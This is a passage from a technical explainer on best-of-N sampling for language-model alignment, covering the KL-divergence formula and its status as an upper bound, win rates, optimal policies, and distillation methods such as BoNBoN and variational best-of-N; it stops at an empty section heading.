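# Best-of-N sampling in alignment theory and practice, 2024

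## What is best-of-N sampling, and where does its KL formula come from?

Best-of-N sampling improves a language model's responses without changing the model. It draws N independent responses to a prompt, scores each with a second model that predicts human preferences, and returns the highest-scoring one. Some papers call it rejection sampling or reranking. It is used in alignment, the effort to make a model's behaviour match what people want. It also gives researchers a simple setting for studying what happens when a system optimizes an imperfect measure of quality. For both uses, it matters how far the selection shifts responses from what the model would otherwise produce. From 2020 until 2024, researchers usually calculated this shift as log N − (N − 1)/N, where log is the natural logarithm.

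### One prompt, four responses

Suppose a user asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue, and N is 4. The language model writes four responses and the scoring model gives each a number:

| Draw | Response | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Air scatters blue light more than red light. | 1.7 |
| 2 | The sky reflects the colour of the sea. | −0.4 |
| 3 | Air scatters short wavelengths most, so blue light reaches the eye from every direction. | 2.3 |
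| 4 | Because of the atmosphere. | 0.3 |

The user receives the third response and never sees the other three. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling them all, or applying any other increasing function to them, would not change the choice. The procedure can only return responses that the language model could already produce, so it changes only how often each one reaches the user.

The reference model writes the responses, and the reward model scores them. The reference model is usually a pretrained language model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. To build their reward model, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020) showed people pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and asked which was better. They then trained a network to score each summary, using the loss −log σ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ is the score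 of the summary the person chose, r₀ is the score of the other, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores correspond to a 50% chance that a person would choose either summary, and a 2-point lead corresponds to a chance of about 88% that they would choose the higher-scoring one.

Such a score is only as good as the judgements behind it. On one subset of the comparisons, the hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73%. The literature therefore distinguishes the proxy reward, the score the procedure optimizes, from the gold reward, which stands for what people want.

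### Measuring improvement and drift

Two numbers summarize what a method like best-of-N sampling does to a model. Both apply to any policy, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible responses to a prompt.

Win rate measures the gain as the probability that a policy's response scores higher than a fresh response from the reference model. Ties count as half, so the reference model's win rate against itself is 0.5. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) prefer win rate to average reward because preference judgements show how responses rank but do not determine the scale of their scores. Stretching that scale unevenly changes the average reward but not the win rate. A high win rate under the proxy reward does not guarantee that people would prefer the same responses.

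KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures the drift. For a policy π, a reference model π_ref and a prompt x, it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))],

where the average E runs over responses y drawn from π. The unit is the nat. A response that π produces twice as often as the reference model contributes log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the average, and the total is zero only when the two policies are identical. Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao give a useful example in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022). If a policy keeps drawing from the reference model until a response falls in some chosen set, its KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability of that set. Insisting on responses from a set with a 1% chance thus costs log 100, or 4.6 nats.

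People who train a model to be more helpful usually want its reasoning, factual knowledge and answer length to stay much as they were. Nobody can test every such trait, so they use KL divergence from the reference model as a proxy. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, first posted in January 2024, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) treat a small KL divergence as a sign that the reference model's capabilities have largely survived. Stiennon and colleagues also wanted to limit drift because a reward model is trained on a certain range of responses, and its scores are less reliable for responses far outside that range.

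KL is a rough measure of how much a policy has been optimized. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL, and that other changes raise KL without affecting the reward.

### The trained alternative

Best-of-N sampling leaves the reference model's weights alone. Its main rival, KL-regularized reinforcement learning, adjusts the weights so as to maximize

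E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r is the reward and β is a positive number that sets the price of drift. This is the optimization step in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard recipe for training a model on human preferences.

The penalty does more than guard against a faulty reward model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that maximizing reward alone drives a language model to put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because the objective contains nothing that values variety. With the penalty in place, the best possible policy has a closed form:

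π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z.

The new policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the exponential factor as the evidence. The third response in the blue sky example scored 0.6 higher than the first, so the new policy multiplies the odds of the third against the first by about 1.8 at β = 1 and by about 400 at β = 0.1.

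Developers can't sample from this solution directly because Z is a sum over every possible response, so they train a model to approximate it, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO repeatedly samples responses from the current model and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely, while limiting how much the model can change in one update. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty in the reward by subtracting β times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities from each summary's score. They set β to 0.05 in their main runs.

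Best-of-N sampling also reweights the reference model in favour of high-scoring responses, but its weights depend on a response's rank rather than the size of its score. This makes an exact calculation possible.

### Deriving the two formulas

The derivation relies on the idealized assumptions that no two responses to the prompt have the same score and that each response is very improbable. The possible responses then form, in effect, a continuous ranking. Gui and colleagues consider these assumptions mild in practice because a language model could write a vast number of different responses.

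For a given prompt, a response's reward quantile u is the share of the reference model's responses that score below it. If the response is drawn at random from the reference model, u is uniform between 0 and 1. This follows from the definition, since the draw has a 10% chance of landing in each tenth of the ranking, and likewise for any other fraction.

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and keeps the best. The best response's quantile is below t only if all N quantiles are below t, which happens with probability t^N. Differentiating gives the density of that quantile, N·u^(N−1). Under the reference model the density is 1 everywhere, so N·u^(N−1) is also the factor by which best-of-N sampling multiplies the probability of a response at quantile u. With N = 4, a response at the very top becomes four times as likely, one at the median half as likely, and one at the 25th percentile one-sixteenth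 as likely.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the responses that best-of-N returns:

KL = ∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · log(N·u^(N−1)) du = log N + (N − 1) · ∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · log u du.

Integration by parts shows that the last integral equals −1/N, and so

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

This is the standard KL formula. The win rate takes one line more. A response at quantile u beats a fresh draw from the reference model with probability u, so the win rate is the average of u over the winners:

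win rate = ∫₀¹ u · N·u^(N−1) du = N/(N + 1).

Beirami and colleagues derive the win rate without calculus. If we draw N + 1 responses from the reference model, give N to best-of-N and keep one as the opponent, each of the N + 1 is equally likely to score highest. Best-of-N therefore wins with probability N/(N + 1).

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 88.9% |
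| 100 | 3.62 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

Most of the gain in win rate comes at small N. Going from 100 draws to 1,000 adds 2.3 nats of KL divergence and less than one percentage point of win rate. The KL divergence also grows slowly, since each doubling of a large N adds only about 0.69 nats.

Best-of-N sampling has a lower KL divergence than sampling only from the top 1/N of the ranking, because it sometimes returns a sample from below that cutoff. With 100 draws, for instance, there is a 37% chance that none comes from the top 1%. Sampling only from the top 1/N would give a KL divergence of exactly log N, as in the example of the chosen set, and the best-of-N figure is almost a full nat lower when N is large.

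The formula was attractive because it depends only on N, and not on the prompt, the language model or the reward model. It reduces calculating the drift of a best-of-N policy to arithmetic. Calculating the drift directly would mean working out how likely the procedure is to return each response, which depends on how the scores of all the others are distributed.

### From a footnote to an axis

The formula entered the language-model literature in a footnote in Appendix G.3 of Stiennon and colleagues' paper. They used best-of-N sampling there to test measures of summary quality, selecting summaries by a given measure, with N as high as 2,048, and checking whether people liked the results. They also compared the method with PPO. At equal average reward, labellers found summaries from the two about equally good, but the PPO policy was farther from the supervised model it had started from. The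 footnote to this comparison gives log N − (N − 1)/N as the KL divergence of best-of-N, without a derivation. Elsewhere, the paper applies the formula in a list of policies, giving 1.2 nats at N = 8, 3.2 at N = 64 and 5.2 at N = 512. The two final PPO policies had KL divergences of 14 and 18 nats.

Hilton and Gao's OpenAI note turned this remark into a method. The note is about Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and it treats KL divergence as the amount a policy has been optimized. According to the note, the formula is exact if the distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single response has a probability above zero. No language model strictly meets this condition, because each response it can write has a positive probability. For language models, the formula is therefore at best a close approximation, and how close depends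 on how improbable the responses are relative to N. Beirami and colleagues observe that the derivation left this requirement implicit.

The note paired the formula with a method for estimating the expected gold reward of best-of-N. The method draws M responses, with M larger than N, and ranks them by proxy reward from worst to best. The response in position i has the highest proxy reward in a randomly chosen group of N with probability C(i − 1, N − 1)/C(M, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the gold rewards with these probabilities as weights gives the estimate. The same M responses can be reused for every smaller N, so one batch is enough to plot a curve of gold reward against the KL values given by the formula.

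Later in 2022, Gao and colleagues plotted their curves this way when they measured how gold reward first rises and then falls under optimization, citing the 2020 appendix for the formula. They took N as high as 60,000, a KL of about 10 nats by the formula. Plotting reward or win rate against KL became the usual way to compare alignment methods. Beirami and colleagues list six works that state the formula as an equality, then prove that it is only an upper bound.

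### N draws for every answer

Best-of-N sampling appeals to developers because it needs no further training of the language model. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, note that developers only have to update the reward model when human preferences change. In WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web, best-of-64 outperformed the model trained with reinforcement learning, though OpenAI notes that this may be partly because best-of-64 could browse many more websites.

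Best-of-N requires extra computation at inference, because it generates and scores N responses for every answer the user sees. Running the draws in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) write that the same hardware produces answers at 1/N the rate, and identify this as the main reason best-of-N has not replaced fine-tuning. The computation also makes large amounts of optimization impractical. A policy trained with reinforcement learning can have a KL divergence of 10 nats from its starting point and still answer in one draw, whereas best-of-N would need about 60,000 draws. Gui and colleagues and the concurrent *BOND* address the same problem, and all three papers propose distillation, which means fine-tuning a model so that one draw from it resembles the output of best-of-N.

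## How far does best-of-N move a model, and what does it gain in return?

A model with only two possible responses shows that the standard KL formula is not exact. Beirami and colleagues began the first version of their paper, in January 2024, with this case. The reference model writes response A or response B with equal probability, and B has the higher reward. Best-of-N returns A only if all N draws are A, which happens with probability 1/2^N, so the output becomes almost certain to be B as N grows. But the reference model already wrote B half the time, so B's probability can at most double. The KL divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The true value is about 0.69 at both N = 10 and N = 1,000, but the formula gives 1.40 and 5.91.

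### Why the formula is an upper bound

In the idealized derivation each response is a single point in a continuous ranking, whereas a real model's response takes up a stretch of it. For a response y, let F be the probability that a draw from the reference model scores no higher than y, and let F⁻ be the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of N draws scores no higher than y with probability F^N, since all N draws must do so, and strictly lower with probability (F⁻)^N. If no two responses have the same score, the difference is the probability that best-of-N returns y:

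π_N(y|x) = F^N − (F⁻)^N.

In the two-response example, B has F = 1 and F⁻ = 1/2, which gives 1 − 1/2^N as before.

The standard formula can overestimate the KL divergence but never underestimate it. To see why, suppose the line from 0 to 1 is divided into one segment per response, ordered from lowest score to highest, with each segment's length equal to the response's probability under the reference model. Sampling from the reference model is then the same as picking a random point on the line and returning the response whose segment contains it. Best-of-N picks N random points and uses the rightmost. The formula gives the exact KL divergence between the distributions of the rightmost point and a single random point. But best-of-N returns only the response, which discards the point's position within the segment. Discarding information cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart, so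 the KL divergence between the responses is at most the KL divergence between the positions.

Beirami and colleagues prove the inequality one segment at a time, which also shows where the gap comes from. The rightmost of N points in a long segment tends to fall near the right-hand end, and the formula includes this tendency in the drift even though it doesn't affect the response. Gui and colleagues prove the same inequality for every policy that reweights responses by an increasing function of their reward quantile.

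The bound holds for every prompt, so it also holds on average over any set of prompts. Published curves that used the formula for the horizontal axis therefore sometimes made best-of-N look worse than it is, but never better. The bound is also useful in practice, because choosing N guarantees an upper limit on the divergence without any measurement. By contrast, a developer who trains with a KL penalty has to estimate the divergence from samples, which Gui and colleagues describe as a very high-dimensional problem, and training can exploit errors in the estimate.

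Blockwise best-of-N, a variant that selects during writing, draws N continuations of a fixed length, keeps the best, and repeats from there until the response is complete. Beirami and colleagues show that its KL divergence also has an upper bound, which is the standard formula multiplied by the average number of blocks. With N = 4 and ten blocks, the bound is 6.4 nats. For ordinary best-of-N, the standard formula reaches that value only at about 1,600 draws, so frequent selection can permit a lot of drift even when N is small.

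### When the gap matters

If no response has a probability above δ, the formula exceeds the true KL divergence by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. For N = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁹, the formula gives 5.91 nats, and the bound on its error is about 0.002 nats. The bound is often far larger than the actual error. For a model with a million equally likely responses and N = 1,000, the bound is about 2 nats, but the actual error is less than a millionth of a nat. The paper's conclusion gives a simpler rule of thumb based on the product of N and the reference model's probability of the returned response. The formula is accurate when this product is far below 1 and can fail badly when it is far above 1.

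The failures come from probable responses at the top of the ranking. Let ε be the reference model's probability of the highest-scoring response. Once N is many times larger than 1/ε, best-of-N returns that response almost every time, and the KL divergence levels off at log(1/ε), while the formula keeps rising. Beirami and colleagues prove that the gap is at least

(1 − e^(−Nε)) · log(Nε) − 1,

which grows like log(Nε) when N is large. In the two-response example at N = 1,000, this lower bound is 5.21 nats, and the actual gap is almost the same.

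The true KL divergence can level off more than once as N grows. One of the paper's constructed examples has five possible responses. The best has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. With a hundred draws, best-of-N usually returns the second-best response, and the KL divergence is close to log 4, or 1.39 nats. As N approaches 10,000, the draws begin to include the best response and the KL divergence climbs again, towards 9.2 nats, a pattern that no formula depending only on N can capture.

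### An estimator and a small test

The authors propose an estimator that uses one more piece of information, the reference model's probability of the response that best-of-N returned. Writing this probability as p, the estimate is

(1 − p)^N · [log N + (N − 1) · log(1 − p) − (N − 1)/N] + [1 − (1 − p)^N] · log([1 − (1 − p)^N]/p).

The expression comes from a tighter upper bound, which treats the top response as a single block and everything below it as continuous. That bound requires ε, which developers do not usually know, so the estimator uses p instead. The estimate is close to the standard formula when Np is tiny, because the first term dominates, and close to log(1/p) when Np is large, because the second term does. In the two-response example at N = 10, the estimator gives 0.687 nats, against a true value of 0.685.

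Beirami and colleagues prove that the estimate never exceeds the standard formula, but a further guarantee for it remains a conjecture. The estimate also varies from run to run because it depends on which response wins. The variation can be large when a rare, high-scoring response appears in only some batches of N.

A test on a real language model used the 9-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, with four prompts hand-picked from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. The prompts asked for the capital of France, a sentence about rain rewritten as a yes/no question, an explanation of what a computer motherboard does, and three tips for staying healthy. The reference model often gave the same response repeatedly to two of them. For "What is the capital of France?" the standard formula was already loose at around N = 20, while the new estimator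 stayed close to the tighter upper bound.

The two rewards in this test were the log-likelihood of the response under the reference model and brevity, and neither was a learned reward model. Ranking by log-likelihood always puts the most probable response at the top, which makes ε as large as it can be. Brevity probably has a similar effect, since short answers tend to be more probable than long ones. The test therefore shows that the formula can fail on ordinary prompts at small N, but not how often it does so with the reward models that developers use.

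Gui and colleagues replied in a footnote that the true KL divergence is almost equal to the formula in practice, since each response is so improbable. Their appendix supports this with a bound on the gap. Like Beirami and colleagues' bound, it depends on the chance that two independent draws are identical. The two groups agree on the mathematics but have different prompts in mind. If a model writes a 100-token answer (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives each token a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and no feasible N could make the formula noticeably wrong. If the model instead answers a factual question with one particular wording 30% of the time, and the reward model ranks that wording highest, the KL divergence cannot exceed 1.20 nats, but the formula gives 2.05 at N = 20. The formula is therefore safe for summaries, essays and open-ended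 dialogue, but unreliable for short factual answers, yes/no questions and classification.

### A ceiling on the win rate

Repeated responses limit the gain as well as the drift. Beirami and colleagues prove that the win rate is at most N/(N + 1) for any language model when ties count as half. The January 2024 version of their paper had no results on win rate. They added them in the January 2025 revision, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year. By then Gui and colleagues had published N/(N + 1) as the exact win rate in the continuous case.

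Ties account for the difference. When N is very large, best-of-N almost always returns the top response, but a fresh draw from the reference model matches it with probability ε. The win rate therefore approaches 1 − ε/2 instead of 1. In the two-response example, it can't rise above 75%, however large N is. If no response has probability above δ, the shortfall from N/(N + 1) is at most (N − 1)δ/2, which is negligible for long text.

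### The best possible exchange

With both quantities in hand, Gui and colleagues worked out the highest win rate that any policy can reach at a given KL divergence. They assumed a continuous ranking, so a policy's win rate is the average reward quantile u of its responses. Maximizing that average under a limit on KL is KL-regularized reinforcement learning with the quantile in place of the raw score, so the solution has the same form as before:

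π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(c · u)/Z.

The constant c is positive and grows with the KL allowance. The win rate and KL divergence of this optimal policy are

win rate = e^c/(e^c − 1) − 1/c,

KL = c · (win rate) − log((e^c − 1)/c).

Best-of-N instead reweights responses in proportion to u^(N−1). At N = 2 its KL divergence is 0.193 nats, and the optimal policy with the same divergence has c ≈ 2.29. Best-of-2 gives the lowest-ranked response a weight of 0 and the highest-ranked a weight of 2, while the optimal policy gives them weights of about 0.26 and 2.55. The optimal policy has a win rate of 67.6%, against 66.7% for best-of-2. According to Gui and colleagues, this difference is the largest at any N.

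Methods that select among finished responses are not always near-optimal. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-N with rewind-and-repeat, which samples until a response reaches a fixed score. If a share w of the reference model's responses reaches that score, its KL divergence is log(1/w) and its win rate is 1 − w/2. The table below uses the continuous formulas to compare all three policies at equal KL divergence.

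| N | KL divergence (nats) | Rewind-and-repeat | Best-of-N | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 58.8% | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 73.5% | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 85.0% | 88.9% | 89.0% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Best-of-N approaches the optimum at large N because nearly all its weight falls close to u = 1, where log u is almost equal to u − 1. This makes u^(N−1) almost proportional to exp((N − 1)u), which has the optimal form. Rewind-and-repeat makes better use of computation because it stops as soon as it finds a good enough response. With a threshold that one response in four passes, it needs four draws on average and wins 87.5% of the time, compared with 80% for best-of-4. However, it also drifts more than twice as far, 1.39 nats against 0.64.

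The optimality theorem assumes a continuous ranking, and the evidence outside that case is weaker. In an example with three possible responses, with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-N and the optimal policy again had very similar curves of win rate against KL. They also conjecture that best-of-N on a real language model never achieves a higher win rate for a given KL than it would in the continuous case.

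The result also depends on measuring success by win rate. If the goal is instead the highest average reward, the optimal policy weights responses by exp(r/β), where r is the raw score, so the size of a win matters as well as its frequency. Gui and colleagues accept that win rate is the wrong goal when scores have an absolute meaning.

### Average reward and very long responses

A second optimality result does concern average reward. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) compare best-of-N with the policy that has the highest expected reward within a fixed KL budget. They first show that any policy within the budget that earns nearly as much reward as this optimal policy must also be close to the optimal policy in KL divergence. To prove that best-of-N is close to the optimal policy, it is then enough to show that the two earn nearly the same reward.

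That step relies on two strong assumptions. The reference model is memoryless, so it draws every token independently from the same distribution. The reward is linear, so each token has its own score and the response's reward is the sum. Under these assumptions, only the frequencies of the tokens in a response matter. For a response of m tokens, the chance that its frequencies match a distribution δ nats away from the reference model's is roughly exp(−mδ), so we can expect one such response in about exp(mδ) draws. With N = exp(mδ), the token frequencies of best-of-N responses converge on those of the optimal policy with a budget of mδ nats as the responses get longer, and the KL divergence between the two policies, divided by m, goes to zero.

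The theorem guarantees only per-token convergence, so the total divergence between the policies could still grow, provided it grows more slowly than the length. The required N grows exponentially with length. A budget of 0.1 nats per token needs about 22,000 draws for 100 tokens and nearly 500 million for 200. Real language models are also far from memoryless, since each token depends heavily on the ones before it.

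Yang and colleagues expect the result to extend further and offer some numerical support. For randomly generated distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, the KL divergence of best-of-N from the optimal policy stayed within 0.01 nats for every N up to 1,000. It stayed below 0.5 nats with fewer than ten outcomes. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives a related approximation, also under strong assumptions, in which best-of-N behaves like the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β). The effective β falls slowly as N grows, dropping to a little over a third of its value when N rises from 10 to 10,000.

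### The same reward ranks and judges

In all these results, the reward that selects the response also measures the gain. Suppose a reward model gave every possible response a fixed score unrelated to its quality. Best-of-100 would still have a KL divergence of 3.62 nats and a win rate of 99% under that reward, and would be almost exactly optimal. But people would prefer its responses to ordinary ones only about half the time. The theorems hold for any ranking, good or bad, so they establish only how efficiently best-of-N raises the proxy reward. The effect on the gold reward depends on how often the reward model is wrong about the responses it scores highest.

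## Can a model be trained to imitate best-of-N?

The most direct way to imitate best-of-N is to run it on a large set of prompts and fine-tune the reference model on the winning responses. Amini and colleagues note that Meta did this repeatedly when it built Llama 2. With unlimited data, this method would reproduce the best-of-N policy exactly, because no other policy gives the winning responses as high an average log-probability.

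Training a model on best-of-N winners works poorly in practice. Gui and colleagues found only a marginal improvement over the reference model. Amini and colleagues tried 16 values of N between 10 and 600, and their models drifted too far from the reference model for the reward they gained. One likely reason is that a winning response shares most of its wording and content with ordinary responses, and training copies all of it without identifying what made it win. Gui and colleagues add that the method discards the losing responses, which could show the model what to avoid.

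### Learning from the best and the worst

Two existing methods learn from pairs of responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring each as a log-ratio against the reference model. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses the same log-ratios but aims for a fixed gap of 1/(2β) between them, so a smaller β lets the model drift further from the reference model.

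BoNBoN, the method that Gui and colleagues proposed in June 2024, applies IPO's loss to the best and worst of N responses. Developers normally find β by trial and error, but here the structure of best-of-N determines the right gap. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of a response at reward quantile u by N·u^(N−1). If the best of the N responses has quantile u_max and the worst has u_min, the logarithms of their two factors differ by

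(N − 1) · (log u_max − log u_min).

Each quantile is uniform between 0 and 1, so −log u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The smallest of N such values averages 1/N, and the largest averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. Subtracting one from the other gives the average gap:

target gap = (N − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)).

For N = 8, the target is 18.15 nats, which means multiplying the odds of the best response against the worst by about 76 million. The best response gains only 1.20 nats on average. The worst loses about 17, because best-of-8 would almost never return it.

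The full loss combines two terms:

loss = α · [−log π(y_best|x)] + (1 − α) · [gap − target gap]².

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the winner, and the second is the IPO term. The IPO term constrains only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so a model trained on it alone can satisfy it by making both less likely, provided the loser's probability falls by a larger factor. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. The fine-tuning term prevents this by keeping the winner probable, and the IPO term makes up for the weakness of plain fine-tuning by also using the loser.

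Gui and colleagues describe best-of-N as the minimizer of both terms. This is true of the first term but only approximately true of the second, because the formula gives the average gap and the squared loss pulls every pair towards that average. At N = 2 the target is 1, and the exact best-of-2 policy has an expected squared loss of 1, while a policy that weights responses by exp(2u) has a loss of only 1/3. The error does little harm here, since exp(2u) belongs to the family of policies with the highest possible win rate for their KL divergence.

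Gui and colleagues used Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, on two tasks. One was single-turn dialogue, with 106,754 examples from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. The other was summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR collection, with 14,764 prompts. They fine-tuned the model on the responses that people had preferred, drew eight new responses per prompt, and kept the best and the worst. The same off-the-shelf reward model ranked the eight responses, replaced the human labels in the data for the rival methods, and scored the final models. Because the proxy reward and the gold reward were identical, the results measure how well BoNBoN imitates best-of-8 but not whether people would like the responses.

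With α = 0.005, which made the two terms contribute about equally, BoNBoN reached a win rate of around 85%, compared with a theoretical 88.9% for best-of-8. DPO and IPO could match BoNBoN's win rate, but only by changing the model's behaviour much more, at times nearly doubling the average length of its responses. When asked to list dirty words, the BoNBoN model declined in one short sentence, while the IPO model added a digression on why people find words offensive. Estimates of KL divergence did not reflect these differences in length, which weakens the case for using KL as a proxy for every unwanted change.

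The calculated gap generally gave a better balance than gaps five times larger or smaller, so the method needs little tuning. The loss also mattered independently of the data. When Gui and colleagues trained models with DPO and IPO on the same best-and-worst pairs, BoNBoN still performed much better.

### Matching the whole distribution

Amini and colleagues, who posted their paper a month later, treat imitation as a problem of matching distributions. Let π_N be the best-of-N policy and π the model in training. Fine-tuning on the responses that best-of-N returns minimizes the forward KL, KL(π_N ‖ π), which averages over those responses. This penalizes the model for giving low probability to any response that best-of-N might return, so the model tends to spread its probability widely. Variational best-of-N minimizes the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_N), which averages over the model's own responses.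 This penalizes the model for producing responses that best-of-N would rarely return, so the model tends to concentrate its probability on good responses.

The reverse KL has a simple bound. If a response has reward quantile u and probability p under the reference model, best-of-N returns it with probability (u + p)^N − u^N. Expanding the power gives a sum of positive terms, the first of which is N·u^(N−1)·p. Dropping the other terms and the factor N leaves

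−KL(π ‖ π_N) ≥ (N − 1) · E[log u] − KL(π ‖ π_ref).

With a continuous ranking, the bound and the full objective differ by exactly log N, a constant, so they have the same optimum. Models that Amini and colleagues trained on the bound performed about as well as models trained on the full objective.

Dividing the bound by N − 1 gives the objective for KL-regularized reinforcement learning, with log u as the reward and β = 1/(N − 1). At N = 1 the best policy is the reference model, and as N grows the best policy concentrates on the highest-scoring response. Because the reward is logarithmic, moving a response from the 10th percentile to the 20th raises the reward as much as moving one from the 50th to the top, so the objective puts more weight on avoiding bad responses than on improving good ones.

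Since u depends only on rank, rescaling the reward model's scores doesn't change the objective. This is useful because reinforcement learning is sensitive to the scale of rewards. It also means developers can train with PPO as usual once they know the quantiles.

Amini and colleagues estimate each quantile by drawing M responses from the reference model and calculating the share that score lower. They do this once, before training, so the training loop takes no longer than ordinary PPO. N is a number in the objective, so raising it does not require more samples, whereas BoNBoN has to draw N responses for every prompt. To check the estimates, they compared the score distributions from M samples and from 600 samples for each of 5,000 prompts. The two differed significantly for 1.14% of prompts at M = 100, 0.06% at M = 200 and none at M = 250. In a separate run with N = 10, as few as 32 samples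 per prompt, which took ten minutes on one GPU, gave competitive results.

The estimates are weakest at the very top of the ranking, where a large N matters most. With 200 samples, every response that beats them all gets the same estimate, so the method cannot rank responses within roughly the top 0.5%. About 39% of the responses that best-of-100 returns lie in that range. Amini and colleagues used these settings in their summarization experiment and filled the gap by extrapolating from a smooth curve fitted to the estimates.

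Their first experiment trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write film reviews with positive sentiment. The reward was a classifier's estimated probability that a review was positive. They trained 32 or 33 models with each method, varying N or β, and plotted each model's gain against its KL divergence. They then counted the models on the Pareto front, meaning those that no other model beats on both measures.

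| Method | Share of the front, win rate against KL | Share of the front, average reward against KL |
|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-N | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

Variational best-of-N is the only method that did well on both the win-rate and average-reward plots. DPO nearly matched it on win rate and PPO came closest on average reward, as one might expect from what each optimizes. Best-of-N, run at inference, outperformed all four. These shares measure how often a method's models reached the front, but not how far the rest were from it.

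The second experiment used Pythia-2.8B to summarize Reddit posts, with N = 100. A 2.8-billion-parameter reward model guided the training, and a separate 6.9-billion-parameter model scored the summaries, so a policy could not score well just by exploiting quirks of the reward model used in training. Amini and colleagues sampled summaries at temperatures of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A temperature of 1 uses the model's own probabilities, and lower temperatures make sampling less random by favouring the most likely tokens.

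Best-of-N had the highest win rate and average reward at every temperature. Variational best-of-N came closest, and it did significantly better than PPO at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5 but was comparable to it at 0.75 and 1. All the trained methods did about as well on posts from other parts of Reddit as on the relationship-advice posts used in training.

The comparison with PPO is less conclusive than it looks because it tested each method at only one setting. Amini and colleagues call PPO's β of 0.05 equivalent to N = 100, but their own conversion, N = 1/β + 1, gives N = 21. The settings can't be exactly equivalent anyway, because PPO maximized raw scores while the other method maximized log quantiles. Part of the difference in results may therefore come from how strongly each run penalized drift. The sentiment experiment is better evidence because it tested a wide range of settings.

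### Why the two papers disagree about BoNBoN

BoNBoN clearly beat DPO in Gui and colleagues' experiments but did less well in Amini and colleagues' tests. It rarely reached the Pareto front in their sentiment task. In their summarization task, it was competitive at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, but at higher temperatures its average reward fell sharply, to near or below that of the untrained reference model.

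An implementation error is one possible explanation. Amini and colleagues ran their own version of BoNBoN, and their paper gives the target gap as 1 divided by the correct value. For N = 8, this is 0.055 nats instead of 18.15, and it shrinks further as N grows. If their code used the printed formula, the IPO term would have kept the model close to its starting point, and the comparison would not have tested BoNBoN as designed. However, the mistake may be only in the paper.

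The training data also differed. The sentiment task had 5,000 prompts, while the original experiments had more than 100,000 dialogues. For each sentiment prompt, BoNBoN trained on only two responses, while DPO trained on six, arranged into 12 comparisons. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this gave DPO a slight advantage over the other methods, including their own. In Gui and colleagues' runs on best-and-worst pairs, DPO trained on one pair per prompt, as BoNBoN did.

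Sampling temperature could explain some of the conflict between the summarization results. If Gui and colleagues sampled at a low temperature, the results would be compatible, because both papers would show BoNBoN performing well at low temperatures. The papers also emphasize different side effects. Gui and colleagues' most striking finding concerned response length, which the sentiment task's three metrics did not include.

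Each group found that its own method performed best among the trained ones, and Gui and colleagues did not compare BoNBoN with PPO. BoNBoN's low ranking is a reason to doubt that it works well in every setting, but the ranking is weak evidence against the method itself because of the inverted formula.

### Imitating a moving target

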